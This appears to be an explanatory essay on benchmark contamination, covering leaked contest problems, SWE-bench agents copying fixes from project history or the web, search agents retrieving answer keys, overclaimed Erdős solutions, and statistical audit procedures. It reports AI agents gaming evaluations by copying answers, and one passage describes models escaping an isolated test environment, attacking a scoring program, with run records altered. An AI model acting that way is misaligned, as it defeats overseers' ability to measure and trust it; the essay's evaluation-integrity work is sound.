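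Math contests soon became too easy for AI models. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, according to an earlier version of the abstract of *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes how MathArena has retired its contests and now takes questions from new research papers. For its ArXivMath test, an AI model reads the abstracts of recent papers and rejects about 95% of them. It then reads the remaining papers in full and writes questions that those papers answer. A second automated check looks for hints and for answers that were already known, and a person reviews the remaining questions. Each monthly edition costs about $100 and takes a day of the reviewer's time, and the team retires it after three months. The models being tested can run code but have no internet access, because they could otherwise find the source paper.

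In October 2026 the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 80.6% on MathArena's current research tests. GPT-5, the best model a year earlier, scored just under 20%. A paper's date is only a rough guide to when its result became available, because mathematicians often give talks or circulate drafts first.

### A contest problem on Quora

Balunovic and colleagues checked whether the contest problems were really new by using OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI search agent, to search online for similar problems. It found some for 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifier for the US olympiad, and for one problem in HMMT, a harder and less famous contest.

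The first AIME problem was to find the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base *b*, "17" means b + 7 and "97" means 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56, which leaves only the bases 21 and 49. Somebody had already asked on the question-and-answer site Quora in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7, so a model that remembered that page would have had little to do except add the two bases.

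Balunovic and colleagues say that the eight problems were mostly easy and did not affect the overall results. That is plausible for the strongest models, which would have solved them anyway. But the eight make up more than a quarter of the marks, which could matter for a weaker model. Nobody has shown that any model trained on these pages, however, and resemblance alone doesn't make a problem unfair, because contests are supposed to reward people who recognise a familiar method.

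Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, suggest a way to tell how much a model depends on familiar wording. Before scoring, researchers choose changes to the questions that should not affect the model's performance, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra clause. They then report the model's scores on the original and changed versions. A large drop suggests that the model learned a pattern rather than the reasoning behind it.

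### Code that comes with its own fix

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix bugs reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and its changes must pass tests it cannot see. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these problems that software engineers reviewed in 2024.

Programmers keep a history of every change to a project, and the copies that models worked on sometimes included changes made after the bug report. A model could search the history, find the official fix and copy it without internet access. Angulo and colleagues cite a 2025 report of this problem by SWE-bench's maintainers and a 2026 study in which scores fell once researchers blocked access to later changes.

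Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, measured how often Claude Opus 4.8 took such shortcuts on tasks from public projects. In 9% of the runs Cursor examined, the model found the fix in the project's history. In 57%, it found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. Deleting the later history would therefore not have prevented the more common shortcut. For one bug from 2019, the fix was also available on the test computer, which had a newer, corrected version of the program installed.

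OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and models' exposure to the benchmark during training. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", although the problem never mentioned that name.

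To check for exposure in training, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three recalled details of some fixes. Gemini 3 Flash recited one after receiving little more than the problem's ID. Because GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed them, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

The two faults make each other worse. About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%. Beyond that point, a model could gain a lot by remembering what the faulty tests required. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem did not, and correctly placed it in a later version of the software.

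OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder signs of exposure. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark.

### Search agents that find the answer sheet

A model that has never seen a problem can still look up the answer. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied three search agents from the company Perplexity. For about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts, the agents retrieved a copy of the exam with its answers. In one case an agent worked out its own answer, then replaced it with the one in the copy. The copies were on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. Restricting access to the original would not have been enough to prevent this, since anyone allowed to download a dataset can upload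 it again.

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. Because so few questions were affected, this changes the overall score by half a point at most. That is too little to reverse the order of o3 and o4-mini, their example of a close result, which were 2.2 points apart. But blocking one site leaves copies available in blogs and papers. The problem also depends on the search tool, since agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved pages from Hugging Face.

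Older exams are much more exposed. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an Alibaba agent on six sets of medical questions. The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which exam-preparation sites have copied for years. When it found an answer, it was right more than 95% of the time. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam.

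Wang, Zhang and colleagues also report that such leaks inflated scores on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam by up to 4%. This figure is less reliable because it matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which its searches found no suspicious sites (20.8%), and those 77 may have been harder. Their detector found an explicit answer in the agent's search results for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added about two points.

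### "Open" problems with published solutions

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, began listing them on a website. Bloom thought many of the more obscure ones might be solved with modern techniques, leaving a core of difficult problems, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

In a since-deleted post in October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. GPT-5 had found papers that already solved the problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom, whose site lists the problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, according to The Decoder.

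The literature search behind the announcement was useful. According to *Scientific American*, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one problem and received a reference to a solution. He and Mark Sellke, who was working at OpenAI, then looked for solutions to others in the same way. Like the *Nature* article on EntreMed's cancer drugs, these solutions had already been published, but few people had connected them with the problems. A test of mathematical reasoning that included these ten problems would have counted GPT-5's successful literature search as reasoning.

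### Checking whether a proof is new

Two months later, Google DeepMind ran a much larger test, and its mathematicians searched the literature before announcing anything. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes how an AI agent called Aletheia attempted all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia checked its own work and returned 212 possible solutions. Human graders reached a clear verdict on 200 of them and found that 137 were wrong. Another 50 correctly answered a version of the problem that Erdős had not meant, often a trivial one, and the remaining 13 correctly answered the problem he had meant.

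| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| New solution to the whole problem | 2 |
| New solution to part of the problem | 3 |
| Correct solution that people later found in earlier work | 3 |
| Earlier solution that Aletheia itself found | 5 |

Checking for earlier solutions took longer than any other step. The team's specialists examined each promising proof and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new. They also circulated the solutions privately before publication. At one stage they believed nine solutions were new, but by the end the count had fallen to five.

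An ordinary search could easily miss the earlier solutions. One problem was answered by a passing remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have realised that Erdős had asked the question. Another was a variant of a problem from a 2012 contest to select China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues think it quite likely that people had also found the remaining solutions years ago but never published them because they seemed unimportant, so they describe their count of new results as an upper bound.

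Feng and colleagues read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning for the three rediscovered solutions and found no sign that it had copied the earlier work. This rules out the possibility that the agent looked up a solution and quoted it, but not that the model had learned the solution in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

A proof can therefore be correct without being new. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, gives very strong evidence that a proof is correct. It does not show whether someone else proved the same thing in 1981. It also does not guarantee that the formal statement matches what Erdős meant, which is why those 50 correct answers had so little value.

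For a benchmark, however, an earlier solution matters only if the model could have had access to it. If Aletheia had never encountered the 1981 remark in any form, its proof demonstrated reasoning as well as a new result would have. It would then be fair to count the proof toward the model's score, though wrong to announce it as a discovery. Nobody outside the developer can search the training data, so finding an earlier publication casts doubt on the score without showing that it is wrong.

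### Substitutes for a market price

Market prices are almost no help with this doubt, because someone who comes across a forgotten proof usually has no related asset to trade. A prediction market might offer a contract on whether anyone will solve a famous conjecture by a certain date, but its price would reflect only solutions that traders had heard about, and the solutions that spoil a benchmark are often ones nobody has noticed.

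Benchmark organisers can instead keep the answers secret until every model has finished. This stops models from copying the official solution, but they can still find one that someone else has posted. For example, AIME's organisers do not publish their problems before the exam, but the Quora question was already online.

A stricter approach uses problems whose answers nobody knows. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on Bloom's site in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, so the organisers need no answer key that could leak. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them. Bloom picked the problems for their interest and difficulty, so they are less likely to have a forgotten solution than the obscure problems that Aletheia solved. But a problem stops being useful for this kind of test as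 soon as anyone publishes a solution. According to Epoch AI's web page for *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI released more than 700 proofs in October 2026, including solutions to many of the 68.

Organisers can also keep the problems private. Angulo and colleagues argue that this stops models from training on the problems but leaves four other ways a score can mislead. A model may have trained on the sources used to write the problems. For example, if researchers write private questions about genetic diseases from published case reports, a model that has read the reports may know the answers. A model may also have trained on the later discovery that settled a question, or on many problems of the same type. Or it could obtain the answer during the test.

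Private tests are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract questions. Outsiders cannot check private problems for mistakes, and Balunovic and colleagues object that the owners may show the problems to only some organisations.

Angulo and colleagues want researchers to check the record of every run, because a model can find an answer during one run and not the next. They also recommend cutting off the internet, though this can fail if the model is capable enough. In July 2026, models taking a hacking test with relaxed safety settings broke out of their isolated environment and into another company's systems. OpenAI, which ran the test, first reported that the models had reached the answers, while outside investigators concluded that the models were attacking the scoring program. The investigators also found that the records of the runs had been altered,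 so checking them would not have been reliable.

Feng and colleagues used literature searches, which can find an earlier solution but can't rule one out. AI has made these searches much easier, as the AIME and Erdős cases show. But a search agent that helps organisers find an old solution can also help a model under test find it.

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on older and newer problems. If it has memorised the older ones, it should do worse on the newer ones. Balunovic and colleagues compared the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and used the scores of human contestants to allow for differences in difficulty. Many models did 10 to 20 percentage points better on the 2024 contest than expected from the human scores, and QwQ-32B-Preview did about 40 points better. The gaps were much smaller for HMMT, perhaps because fewer developers train on it.

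Each contest has only 30 problems, so a gap of 10 points for a single model could easily be chance. For a model that solves about 80% of the problems, the standard error of the difference between two contests can be as large as 10 points. A gap of 40 points is hard to explain by chance. Dekoninck and colleagues report that on MathArena's newer tests, models almost always score very similarly on editions from before and after their release, which suggests that memorisation has had little effect on those tests.

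Similar scores on older and newer problems may not rule out memorisation if the two sets differ in difficulty. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) compared repairs to compilers, the programs that turn code into something a computer can run. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on bugs that people had fixed after the models' release. But with one of the two sets of tools, experts rejected every repair that had passed the tests. With the other, the newer bugs may have been easier, since few were of medium or high difficulty.

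This comparison also misses any leak that affects old and new problems equally. An agent with web access can look up a published fix for a bug from last month as easily as a published fix for a bug from 2019.

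## Whether the finance tests can certify a benchmark as clean

A benchmark is clean if no tested model could reach the answers before giving its own. Finance offers two tests of whether an answer was already public. One is whether someone had disseminated it, and the other is whether a market had priced it in. Neither test involves the model, but organisers could still use them if they usually identified clean benchmarks correctly.

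### Three tests, four cases

The table applies the tests to the heart drug for an AI agent that can search the web and open any page. It uses the American dissemination test from *Faberge* and the price test from *Libera*.

| Situation | Disseminated? | Priced in? | Reachable by the agent? | Error from relying on a finance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret: the committee has voted and nobody has talked | No | No | No | None |
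| Leaked to a few: a member's friends have bought shares until the price reached $14 | No | Yes | Not normally | The price test rejects a fair question |
| Open but obscure: the approval is in the online register, and the stock exchange is closed | No | No | Yes | Both tests accept a contaminated question |
| Widely reported: news agencies have carried the approval and the exchange has been open for hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

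Both finance tests work when everybody knows the outcome or nobody does, but organisers rarely need a test in those cases. In the obscure case, the agent's score would stand under either test even though the agent could have read the answer. Accepting that score is worse than rejecting a fair question, which only makes the benchmark slightly smaller.

The results also depend on the details of the case. If one of the friends had boasted about the vote on a public forum, the agent might have found the post, and the dissemination test would have missed the leak. Once the news was out, both finance tests would reject even a fair forecast from a model with no search tool, so they would rule out every retrospective evaluation.

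The British and Australian rules on obscure sources would probably count the register entry as public. But they would also rule out the forecast from the model without search, because they do not depend on what a particular forecaster can access.

### The burden of proof is reversed

A trading rule treats news as nonpublic until someone has released it widely. If the rule is too strict, a company director has to wait a little longer before buying shares. Investors lose nothing, so courts can accept a rule that is too strict.

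The same error is harmful for a benchmark because a score counts when the information is judged nonpublic. In the Texas Gulf case, the judges treated the ore strike as nonpublic for at least 40 minutes after a minister had announced it in Ontario. An organiser who followed their ruling would have accepted forecasts from an agent that had read the minister's statement.

A company can show that it released its news widely with one dated press release, but a benchmark organiser who wanted to show that an answer was unavailable would have to rule out every web page, forum post, dataset and foreign newspaper. Even a thousand searches that find nothing wouldn't prove this, because they could miss an obscure page that contains the answer.

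Organisers usually cannot show that an answer was nowhere on the internet, but they may be able to show that a particular agent did not receive it. If the agent can reach the web only through a search tool that the organisers run, they can record and read everything the tool returns. They have no such record of what the model learned in training unless its developer opens the training data.

### When the rivals are human

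There is a reasonable case for using wide dissemination as the standard when comparing AI systems with people. Human forecasters search the web too, and finding a neglected government register is part of their skill. A press release also sets the same deadline for everyone, and outsiders can check it, whereas what forecasters can find changes with every new search tool. Dropping every question whose answer existed somewhere would also exclude outcomes that officials have settled but not published, which Ma and colleagues consider legitimate targets.

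The argument works for evidence but not for answers. Suppose an AI system and a group of superforecasters both forecast the drug's approval an hour after it appears in the register. If only the AI system checks the register, it leads because it looked up the result. If both check it, both get Brier scores near zero, and the question no longer measures any difference in their forecasting skill. For example, if the superforecasters lead by 0.020 Brier points on ordinary questions, and both sides look up the answers to a fifth of the questions, the overall lead shrinks to 0.016. The AI system then seems closer to human performance, although its forecasting hasn't improved.

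Equal permission to search doesn't give people and agents equal access, since an agent can run far more searches than a person has time for. A reachability standard would keep the unpublished outcomes, because neither people nor agents can obtain them.

Dissemination is a sensible standard for testing a different claim, that a system can tell its users about an outcome before most people hear of it. A government that wants early warning might value this highly. Researchers who want to compare forecasting ability can avoid the dispute by having both sides answer at the same time, before the outcome is first disclosed.

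### What prices can still contribute

A price jump at an announcement shows only that traders had not fully acted on the answer earlier. Some people may already have had it. EntreMed's shares more than quadrupled on results that *Nature* had published five months before. In *Libera*, the shares kept rising after the magazine went on sale, although the printing workers had already read it.

A flat price before the announcement does not prove that the outcome was unavailable, either. People who know the outcome may not trade on it because they are honest, they fear prosecution, or the exchange is closed. If investors already expect the outcome, trades by people who learn it early barely move the price. The agent under test does not trade, so it could read the register without affecting the price.

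These signs are still evidence. A large jump in the price of a heavily traded share makes it less likely that the answer was already on a page that many investors watch, because someone would probably have traded on it before the jump. Organisers should also have closed the question by the time of the jump at the latest.

A price that rises before the news is more informative than a flat one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that organisers think there is a 10% chance that an answer leaked, and that a noticeable run-up occurs in 40% of cases with a leak and 10% of cases without one. Seeing a run-up would raise their estimate to about 31%, while a flat price would lower it only to about 7%. Whatever the exact numbers, a flat price is weak reassurance if many leaks leave prices unmoved. Organisers should therefore use prices to decide which questions to investigate, and never to clear a question.

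Many questions have no market price anyway, and even where one existed, Nechepurenko could seldom calculate a reliable leakage score from it.

### An event study on the models themselves

A common check for leaks in a retrospective test, like the one on mathematics contests, compares a model's scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can suggest a leak where there is none. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have learned the outcomes in training. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions, by 0.044 to 0.061 Brier points.

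This is probably because a model knows more about the months just after its training than about later ones. That knowledge is legitimate, but it produces the same pattern as a leak. Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone are not enough to tell the two apart. Any amount of leakage, from none up to the maximum the scoring scale allows, could have produced the same results, and adding more questions does not narrow the range. The joint-hypothesis problem in event studies is similar.

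The remedies also resemble those in finance. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from the training data, while memorised outcomes should stop at the cutoff, so a sudden drop in performance at that date suggests a leak, much as an abnormal return on a known date suggests news. Researchers can also subtract the change in performance of a second model whose training data could not have included the outcomes, as an event study subtracts the movement of the market. The second model must lose accuracy over time at about the same rate as the first. When Zhang and Stadie used the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo as the second model, the estimated leak in a Qwen model rose to 0.055. They regard that estimate as an error caused by the poor match between the two models.

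With these methods, Zhang and Stadie compared four leading models with two clean ones and found no significant drop at any model's own cutoff. In a separate comparison with forecasts that other GPT models had made in real time, they found a drop of 0.078 for GPT-5.5 at its December 2025 cutoff, though this estimate relies on only 60 questions from before that date. They call the drop a sign of contamination, "not an accusation".

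The negative results are weak evidence that a benchmark is clean. In the comparison of four models, the tests could reliably detect only drops of 0.05 to 0.11, and much smaller leaks can change a ranking. Zhang and Stadie write that a negative result limits how large a leak could be but does not certify that there is none.

### How much a leak changes a score

The experiment by El Lahib and colleagues gives a rough idea of what leaks are worth. Their model had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read pages with major leaks, on the same 93 questions. If a share *s* of a benchmark's questions leak and the rest are clean, the expected score is

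(1 − *s*) × 0.242 + *s* × 0.108 = 0.242 − 0.134*s*

Leaks on 5% of questions would improve the score by about 0.007, and leaks on 20% would improve it by 0.027. The four models that Tao and colleagues ranked in ForecastGym scored from 0.217 to 0.244, which is also a gap of 0.027. A model that found leaks on a fifth of the questions could gain as much as that gap if its rivals found none. The top two models differed by only about 0.001, which a leak on a single question could produce, though a difference that small doesn't mean much even without leaks.

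The figures come from different question sets and different models, so the calculation shows only the scale of the problem. An agent that finds one leak among twenty ordinary pages might also benefit less than El Lahib's model, which was given only the leaking pages.

The formula also treats every leaking question alike, which is unrealistic. Zhang and Stadie suppose that a leak moves a forecast part of the way from its honest value towards the outcome. If the leak moves it by a fraction *w*, the remaining error is 1 − *w* of the original. The Brier score squares the error, so the improvement is

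honest score × *w*(2 − *w*)

Suppose a model without leaked information would have given the heart drug a 40% chance of approval, and the regulator approves it. The model's score would be 0.36. A vague hint that moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, would cut the score to 0.09 and so achieve three-quarters of the possible gain. A leak can therefore improve a score substantially without revealing the answer.

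The gain also depends on how surprising the outcome was. If the honest forecast had given the actual outcome 90%, leaking the full answer would have improved the score by only 0.01. Leaks on the 20% of questions with the most surprising outcomes would therefore help much more than leaks on an average 20%.

Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of one model on news-style documents that were the same except that only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. When that copy had seen 64 documents about each outcome, its advantage over the other was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula overstated the gain on the hardest questions, so its estimate for those is better treated as an upper limit.

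### A small share of results, a larger share of questions

Researchers who audit search results often report the share of results that leak later information. Ma and colleagues found such information in 1.37% of the results their filter had kept. Even that small share could matter, because one leaking result may be enough to spoil a question.

If results leak independently at a rate *r*, the chance that at least one of *k* results leaks is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*. When Ma and colleagues compared four models, the filter kept an average of six to eight results per attempt. With eight results and a leak rate of 1.37%, about 10% of attempts would contain a leak.

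Leaks tend to cluster, because a widely reported event produces many updated pages. If every leak fell on a different question, 11% of questions would be affected, but if all eight results for a question leaked whenever one did, only 1.37% would be. Researchers can't tell from the share of leaking results where in this range a benchmark falls, so they have to count the affected questions directly.

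Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, reports both figures for a forecasting agent tested on old ForecastBench questions. A second AI model flagged 21 of the 1,377 search results that the agent's filter had kept (1.5%), but these affected 14 of the 76 questions for which the agent searched the web (18.4%). Those questions had about 18 results each, so about 24% of them would have been affected if the leaks had been independent. The actual share was lower because the leaks were clustered.

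Not all of those leaks would have changed a forecast. The second model wrongly flagged some pages, including one about Ethiopia because it linked to a later report. Ma and colleagues also counted any fact from after the permitted date as a leak, whether or not it revealed the answer. If 10% of questions contain a leak but only a quarter of those leaks are as useful as the major ones in El Lahib's experiment, the score improves by about 0.003 instead of 0.013.

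### What it means to find nothing

Suppose an auditor checks *n* randomly chosen questions and finds no leaks. Other questions in the benchmark may still leak. If a share *r* of all questions leak, the chance that *n* random checks find none is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 3/*n* of the questions leak.

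Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and advises researchers to ask how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. For example, a trial that never tested patients' livers would find no liver damage, however many patients it enrolled.

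An auditor who misses some leaks needs a larger sample to give the same assurance. If the auditor catches a share *d* of them, the limit becomes 3/(*nd*). El Lahib and colleagues' AI judge had an F1 score of 0.82 for pages that directly revealed the answer. F1 combines misses and false alarms. If the two were equally common, the judge missed about 18% of such pages. The last column of the table therefore assumes that the auditor catches 80% of leaks.

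| Questions checked, with no leak found | Upper limit on the share that leak | Largest gain in score, at 0.134 per leaking question | Upper limit if the auditor catches 80% of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 0.013 | 12.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 0.007 | 6.3% |
| 150 | 2% | 0.003 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.001 | 1.3% |

Leading models' Brier scores often differ by only a few thousandths of a point, so an organiser may need to check hundreds of questions to show that leaks did not decide the ranking. Checking every question eliminates sampling error, but the auditor could still miss a leak.

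A given auditor cannot detect some leaks, however large the sample. Reading individual pages does not show whether a search engine has moved the correct predictions to the top, and auditing search results does not show what the model memorised in training. For these leaks *d* is zero, so a clean sample puts no upper limit on how common they are.

Organisers can measure an auditor's mistakes by including cases whose status they already know. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) applied a measure of training leakage to 827 questions that resolved after every tested model's cutoff, so no such leak was possible. For two methods tested without search, the measure stayed at or below 0.6%, so it rarely raised false alarms. To find out how many leaks an auditor misses, organisers need pages in which they have planted leaks.

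### An audit that ends in a bound

Together, these pieces form a procedure for a live benchmark. Suppose the benchmark has 300 forecasting questions, and the leading agent is ahead of its nearest rival by 0.012 Brier points.

1. **Record what each agent retrieves, and when.** The organisers run the search tool themselves and save every query, result and opened page with its time. As in ForecastGym, the retrieval times prove that the evidence was not from the future, but the answer may already have been out.

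2. **Search for first disclosure.** Once each outcome is known, someone looks for the earliest place where an outsider could have read it, including official registers, foreign newspapers and archived pages. A search of this kind would have found the race report that spoiled the Monaco Grand Prix question. Suppose it shows that 12 answers were out before the forecasts were due.

3. **Inspect prices where they exist.** The organisers look for sharp movements before the forecast date and search again for an early disclosure of those outcomes. Suppose this adds one more doubtful question, for a total of 13. A question without a suspicious price movement stays in the pool for the audit.

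4. **Audit a random sample of questions.** The organisers draw 100 of the remaining 287 questions. Auditors who know the outcomes read everything the agents retrieved for each one. The organisers also plant 20 leaks, and the auditors catch 18. If they find no real leaks, the limit is 3/(100 × 0.9), or about 3.3% of questions.

5. **Rescore without the doubtful questions.** The organisers publish the ranking both with and without the 13 questions, and remove the same ones for every agent. They choose these questions from evidence of disclosure, before looking at the forecasts. If they removed questions because an agent had done surprisingly well, they would punish good forecasting. The smaller set may also contain fewer questions of some kinds, such as regulatory decisions, so the new score does not simply replace the old one.

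6. **Report a bound.** At 0.134 per leaking question, leaks on 3.3% of questions would improve a score by at most about 0.004. If every leak gave away the full answer, and the questions were as hard as those in El Lahib's experiment, the gain would be about 0.008. If the leading agent is still 0.012 ahead after the rescoring, leaks that the auditors could recognise are unlikely to explain its lead. A lead of 0.003 would remain in doubt.

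Leaks on unusually surprising outcomes could be worth more, so the last figure is not an absolute limit. The organisers could test this by also auditing questions on which the leading agent did far better than its rivals, but they should report those results separately from the random sample.

The procedure transfers only partly to other tests. In a retrospective test, organisers also have to estimate what the model learned in training, which requires something like Zhang and Stadie's comparison at the cutoff. For a mathematics problem, they have to search for earlier solutions instead of a first disclosure, and there is rarely a price to inspect.

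Xu and colleagues recommend that researchers list the ways information could still leak despite their precautions. For a live benchmark with a well-recorded search tool, the main ones are later additions to the model's standing instructions and unseen searches run by the developer's servers. Ma and colleagues note that ruling out such hidden channels would require evidence from the developer, which outside organisers can request but cannot produce.
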